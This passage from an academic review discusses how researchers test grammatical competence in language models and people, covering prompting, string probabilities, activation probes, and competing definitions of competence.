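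Limits on people need the same scrutiny. In the main experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, which tested comprehension, people read statements such as *Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary* and then answered a question about who had kissed whom. Those who could look back at the statements were right 85.2% of the time, and those who could not were right 73.0% of the time. GPT-4 scored 81%, between the two groups, and a version of o1 answered every question correctly.

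The researchers think the version without rereading is more natural. It isn't clearly fairer, though, because self-attention lets a model draw on every word of the statement while it processes the question. In that respect, the model is more like a person who can still see the page than one working from memory.

Researchers can also keep the procedure identical and choose a format that suits the models. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) did this with comprehension questions. In each language, people and models answered the same 42 questions three times each, in random order, for a total of 126 answers. Both had to reply in one word, a format in which models had done better in earlier work, and an answer such as "unclear" counted as an error for both.

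### Training for people, examples for models

A test can be unequal for people and models even when both get the same sentences and question. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case involving subject-verb agreement in nested clauses. In *The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old*, for example, the reader has to match *holds* with *man* and then *are* with *keys*. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this sort.

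Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people got instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models got the sentences with no introduction. He put a few examples in the models' prompts to make up for this. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those in the human experiment.

Examples may teach a model something as well as show it what to do, so this result doesn't prove that the models had already mastered nested agreement. But the same is true of people who receive training and feedback. A researcher who worries about this should help both groups or neither.

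The 2023 experiment on the 80 sentences had a less obvious inequality. Dentella and colleagues mixed two easy checks into the list for people, *The new door is red* and \**Red is new door the*. They excluded 14 people who failed a check, a normal precaution against inattention or misunderstanding, so everyone left in the human sample had shown that they understood the task. They did not screen the models this way. A *yes* from a model to \**Red is new door the* would have revealed a problem with the question or a general bias before anyone drew conclusions about the model's grasp of anaphora.

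Millière and Rathkopf add that a task that is trivial for people can still be an obstacle for a model. Leivada and colleagues doubt that judging whether a sentence is grammatical could hide anyone's knowledge, because it feels effortless to most adults. But only experiments on models can show how hard the task is for a model.

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

More data could settle several of these disputes, including whether ordinary speakers agree with the linguists' labels, whether the bias towards *yes* survives a change of instructions, and whether a few examples close the gap. Researchers can also test current models and people on new sentences, presented both singly and in pairs. On most of these points the evidence so far supports Hu and colleagues, although much of it comes from small samples and old models.

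No experiment can settle what "human-like" should mean. On the four phenomena in the 2024 repetition, people agreed with the labels 76.1% of the time. A model that always agreed with the labels would follow the linguists' rules more closely than the participants did but would imitate the participants poorly, since a perfect imitation would also score 76.1%, and on the same sentences. Dentella and colleagues ask whether models can serve as theories of human language, so they count it as a difference when GPT-4 does better than people on grammatical sentences and worse on ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues treat GPT-4's higher overall accuracy in the same results as evidence of strong grammatical ability, and both interpretations can be right.

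The test should depend on its purpose. Someone who wants a model to proofread needs it to judge single sentences correctly, however hard people find the task. For a psychologist who wants to model human reading, the pattern of errors matters more than the score, and a model that is sometimes fooled by the sentence about Russia is a better candidate than one that never is. A linguist who wants to know whether text alone contains enough evidence to learn a rule doesn't need the model to answer questions.

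## Which measurement, if any, shows competence?

Suppose a model gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The keys to the cabinet* but answers *is* when asked which sounds better. Suppose also that a probe of its activations can tell the sentpair's two versions apart. Researchers have defended at least five views about which of these results, if any, shows what the model knows. They disagree partly about how models work and partly about what "competence" means.

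### Can extra time repair a model's errors?

Katzir argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People who fail on a hard sentence may still know the rule, because their success varies with noise, sleep and time. Someone who makes an agreement error, for example, will often correct it on rereading. Katzir thinks that what a model has learned may support the right analysis of a sentence or a wrong one, but that the model never has the right analysis and then fails for lack of memory.

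Katzir's example is *The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang*, which means that the dog painted the cat, the cat taught the mouse, and the mouse sang. GPT-3.5 replied that it was impossible to tell what the mouse or the cat did. When Katzir told it to think a bit longer and answer again, it gave the same reply. He used GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 generally handled such sentences correctly.

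The instruction gave the model hardly any extra time, so this exchange doesn't test the effect of having more. A Transformer puts every token through the same layers, so it can do more computation only by producing more tokens before it answers. GPT-3.5 went straight to its conclusion both times. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes input for the next. Holtzman and Tan recount that researchers in 2022 raised scores on mathematics problems by adding *let's think step by step* to the prompt, without changing the models' parameters. Developers later trained models such as o1 to reason this way.

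Extra computation can therefore correct some of a model's errors. How often it corrects grammatical errors is less clear, because o1's better results on linguistics problems may have had other causes. A cleaner test would be to give one reasoning model the same nested sentences with a short and a long limit on its reasoning. If the model did better with the long limit, it would show the kind of recovery that Katzir says models lack.

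Katzir could answer that the reasoning changes the context, and that the model's output still follows from its parameters and that context. But someone who has sketched a sentence's structure on paper is also responding to new input, so this answer, if it worked, would remove the distinction between competence and performance for people too.

Researchers can also give a model a memory limit. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* cites a 2022 experiment by Michael Hahn and colleagues, who degraded a model's representation of the preceding words. The model's behaviour on complicated nested sentences then resembled people's. Because the limit was artificial, the experiment shows that the distinction between competence and performance can apply to a model, but not that ordinary models have such a limit.

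Newer models make fewer of the errors Katzir discussed. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that they do better than people on agreement in increasingly complex sentences. This is compatible with his view, because he allows that a model's competence may support the right answer. A model whose behaviours conflict is a harder problem for him. If it gives *are* the higher probability but answers *is* when asked, its behaviour can't directly reflect a single competence in agreement. Katzir could say that it has a separate competence for each task, but then his exchanges with ChatGPT would show only how well it answers questions.

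### String probabilities as competence

Hu and Levy propose that if researchers draw the distinction between competence and performance for models, they can naturally place competence in the probabilities a model gives to isolated sentences, and performance in its answers to prompts. Predicting the next token is the basic operation of a language model. A wrong answer may mean only that the model can't answer the question using information that its probabilities contain. If it had perfect access to that information, it would give the same next-word probabilities after *The keys to the cabinet* as after a question asking which word is most likely to follow those words.

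One of Katzir's own examples illustrates why an answer can be a poor guide. He asked GPT-4 which of these two sentences, slightly shortened here, was better English:

- The person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about arrived.
- \*The person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about his new idea arrived.

In the first sentence, the person is the one Mary met and also the one John will talk about. The second breaks a rule because the person has no role in the part about John. GPT-4 preferred it, explaining that it was clearer and more informative. That is a judgment of style, so GPT-4 may not have understood "better" to mean grammatical. (Katzir adds that four other models he tested with colleagues failed on the same rule, so his case doesn't depend on this one answer.)

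*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) supports the proposal by comparing models to children, who use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgments about it. If children are competent speakers, competence can't require the ability to judge sentences.

However, a model also produces string probabilities under particular conditions, and some conditions give more accurate results than others. When Ide and colleagues introduced each sentence as grammatically acceptable, accuracy rose. If the probabilities of isolated sentences were the models' competence, those few introductory words must have increased it. Instruction tuning raises a similar problem, since it sharply lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy under probability scoring while its answers to questions about grammar remained fairly accurate. The more natural interpretation is that tuning made the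 model's probabilities a worse measure of what it knew, although a strict reading of Hu and Levy's proposal implies that the model lost much of its grammar.

Katzir has a more basic objection. In the tradition he defends, a grammar contains no probabilities, because linguists have found no process in syntax or semantics that depends on them, though probability may still help explain how a learner arrives at a grammar. On this view, string probabilities are at best evidence of competence. The later account by Hu and colleagues is compatible with this view, since it treats grammar as one of several influences on a string's probability.

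### Activations as competence

He et al. locate competence in a model's internal representations. Training adapts the output layer closely to next-word prediction, so they argue that its probabilities reflect that task's demands as well as knowledge of language. They also cite earlier studies in which the middle layers often represented syntax better than the last one. They suggest that probing could be a "reliable ground truth" for competence and conclude that string probabilities fall short of it.

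The method He and colleagues use comes from neuroscience. Researchers record brain activity while someone sees or hears something, then train a classifier to predict a property of the stimulus from the recordings. In a 2012 study that He and colleagues cite, Nima Mesgarani and Edward Chang used brain recordings to distinguish speech people were attending to from background speech. If the classifier does better than chance, the recordings contain information about the stimulus. He and colleagues need to go further and infer knowledge of a language from the presence of information.

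That step can fail. Suppose someone who can't read Chinese looks at Chinese sentences, some of which have two characters in the wrong order. Her visual system registers the characters in detail. Given enough labelled recordings of this activity, a powerful classifier might learn to pick out the faulty sentences, but it would have learned the relevant Chinese from the labels, and she would still know none. A simple probe is less likely to learn a grammatical rule by itself, although it can still rely on a shortcut, such as a last word that correlates with the label.

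The probes' higher scores would show that string probabilities underestimate competence only if the probes measured competence, which is disputed. To establish that, researchers would need to show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Yao and colleagues did this for subject number by swapping activations between *key* and *keys*. By contrast, Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer with little effect on its predictions.

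He and colleagues are right that a model may contain more grammatical information than its outputs reveal, but their results don't show how much of that information the model can use.

### Comprehension and production

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak questions whether there has to be one true measure of a model's language ability. He compares prompting to a test of comprehension, because the sentence is part of the model's input, and probability scoring to a test of production, because the researcher treats the sentence as something the model might write. On this view, the two abilities would be equally important even if they drew on different knowledge, and a full assessment would need both. Pasternak calls the division somewhat simplistic and acknowledges that the terms are anthropomorphic.

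The analogy has some appeal because people understand many words and constructions that they never use, but judging a sentence isn't the same as understanding it. A reader can understand \**The keys to the cabinet is on the table* without noticing the error, and can tell that *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical without making sense of it. The analogy fits Pasternak's test sentences better, because a model has to work out what the stress implies to decide whether *Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR* fits the facts.

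As Pasternak notes, prompting and probability scoring also differ in whether the task is explicit. His comparison changes both things at once, but other tests could separate them:

| | Sentence in the input | Sentence in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit task | ask which of two sentences fits the context | ask the model to write the sentence and capitalise the stressed word |
| No explicit task | compare what the model predicts after each sentence | compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

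Pasternak's experiments used the top-left and bottom-right tests. Researchers could run the bottom-left test by measuring the probability of *The bar also serves food* after each version of the sentence about the pub. This probability should be higher after *Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR* than after *Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar*, which rules out food at the bar. The two tests with the sentence in the input should tend to agree if the difference between comprehension and production matters more, while the two explicit tests should tend to agree if explicitness does.

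### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan defend prompting mainly against the view that rigorous research on models has to examine their parameters and activations. They define prompting broadly, as giving a model natural language and observing the text it writes, the probabilities it computes, or both. This definition includes probability scoring, so their argument gives no reason to prefer asking a model about grammar over measuring string probabilities.

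They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording gives the best score, from prompt science, which varies the input to test a claim that could turn out false. One of their examples is a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. An early report on GPT-4 had described impressive new abilities. Researchers who varied the task found that a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, than with most others. The researchers found the limits of the ability and a likely source for it without examining the model's activations.

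Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting and research on a model's inner workings answer different questions. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, what representations and steps it uses, and how those steps are physically carried out. They consider prompting most useful at the first level and the study of parameters and activations most useful at the third, though both can contribute to the second. For example, a grammar test could reveal that a model makes verbs agree with the head noun instead of the nearest noun. Researchers would then have to intervene on the model's activations to find where it tracks the head noun.

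Holtzman and Tan also reject the aim of evaluating a model apart from its prompt. A model by itself only defines probabilities, and it needs a prompt and a way of choosing tokens to answer anything. If a better prompt produces a better result, they count the result as a capability of the system running on that prompt. They compare this to measuring a program's efficiency on particular hardware.

That approach is sensible for someone who wants to use a model, but it doesn't answer the linguist's question. Suppose a model scores 60% with one prompt and 90% with another that explains the rule. Both scores describe how the model performs, but neither shows whether it had already learned the rule from ordinary text.

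Holtzman and Tan also suggest that when a task is hard to describe to a model, the model probably lacks the concepts needed to understand it. A small model may fail a grammar test because it lacks the concept of "acceptable", and still choose the right verb whenever it writes.

### Three meanings of competence

Across these views, "competence" can mean a stored generalisation, a disposition to succeed under good conditions, or information that an observer can extract.

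A stored generalisation is a lasting feature of the model that covers new cases and that the model uses when it processes sentences. Of the three, this is the closest to what Chomsky meant. Katzir's argument requires that nothing can come between the stored rule and the model's behaviour. Millière directly challenges this by suggesting that a competing mechanism may interfere. He et al. also want to measure stored knowledge, but a probe alone shows only that information can be extracted from the model.

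The dispositional meaning fits Hu and Levy's proposal best, if an isolated sentence counts as the best condition for a base model. It also fits Pasternak's account, which in effect describes two dispositions, and Holtzman and Tan's, which includes the prompt in the system.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, develop a definition of this kind. Their example is whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may have the ability but fail in poor light. He may also succeed without it, for instance if he has memorised the answers for those particular vases, or if he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the most damaged.

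To handle both cases, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. The background conditions include the prompt, the tokenizer, the method of choosing words, and whether researchers read written answers or token probabilities.

One proposed behavioural test checks whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when the researcher changes something relevant to X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For verb agreement after *the keys to the cabinet*, replacing *keys* with *key* should reverse the model's preference between *are* and *is*, but replacing *cabinet* with *cabinets* should not. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets both cases wrong.

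A model that answers *yes* to every sentence also fails this test, because changing a sentence's grammar doesn't change its answer. Harding and Sharadin would discard those answers instead of counting the wrong ones as errors, since the model isn't judging grammar. This gives a principled reason not to treat a bias towards *yes* as ignorance of grammar. But they warn against crediting a model with an ability when discarding answers leaves only a narrow range of its outputs.

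For a linguist, the definition is too broad because a model can meet it by using a rule supplied in the prompt. A prompt could explain a rule of an invented language well enough for the model to judge new sentences, even though its training had taught it nothing about that language. Harding and Sharadin regard better prompts as ways of eliciting a capability that the model already has. That is reasonable for studying what a model can do, but researchers who want to know what it learned in training have to exclude prompts that supply the rule.

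Researchers also have to decide which conditions count as good. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking factors that make a model fail despite its competence. A related bias is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently. For example, a model might have a general rule for agreement without representing a sentence as the tree a linguist would draw.

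Researchers can make the opposite mistake by blaming every failure on the test. They need independent evidence of an obstacle, such as the same model failing in the same format on questions it can otherwise answer. Millière also warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Researchers who ignore people's slips may have to ignore some of a model's errors too. But if people's errors reveal more about their grammar than linguists usually assume, researchers should count the errors of both people and models.

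### A model that passes only the probe

Consider an imaginary model tested on 1,000 new sentence pairs about agreement. A simple probe labels 95% of the sentences correctly. The model is right only half the time when asked which sentence is better, and its string probabilities favour the right verb in only half the pairs. Whether it is competent in agreement depends on the meaning:

| Meaning of competence | Verdict | What to test next |
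|---|---|---|
| Extractable information | yes, unless the probe relies on a shortcut | sentences in which the shortcut fails |
| Disposition under good conditions | not in the two conditions tested | other contexts and prompts |
| Stored generalisation | undecided | the effect of changing the activations |

If competence means extractable information, the model has it almost by definition. But the result then depends on the probe as well as the model. A larger probe trained on more labelled examples might extract more information from the same activations, and the model would seem more competent although nothing in it had changed. The model would also count as competent even if it could never choose the right verb, and few people would call a speaker competent in that case.

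On the dispositional meaning, the model has failed so far, but only in two conditions. Suppose it gave the string with the right verb the higher probability in 95% of the pairs when each sentence followed a newspaper paragraph. If the paragraph neither stated the rule nor gave away the answers, the model would probably have learned agreement in training, and the isolated sentences would have been a poor test. If the model failed in every reasonable condition tested, the case against competence would be strong but not conclusive, because another condition could always be tested.

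Harding and Sharadin allow a test to define success by a model's internal states. Researchers could therefore credit this model with the ability to *represent* whether a subject and verb agree. But the probe's score is no evidence that the model can make them agree, which is a different ability.

Whether the model has a stored generalisation depends on why the probe succeeds. The probe may be using a shortcut. The model may compute whether the subject and verb match without using the result for anything else. Or it may have a working mechanism for agreement that is overridden by a stronger one, such as a preference for the more common verb.

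Researchers could test the last possibility by disabling the competing mechanism. If the model then chose the right verb in new sentences, and disabling other parts of the same size had no such effect, the model would have had the rule even though its earlier outputs didn't show it. It would resemble Chomsky's reader, who knows the rule for relative clauses but cannot keep track of three verbs. The reader's obstacle is limited memory, whereas the model's would be a competing preference.
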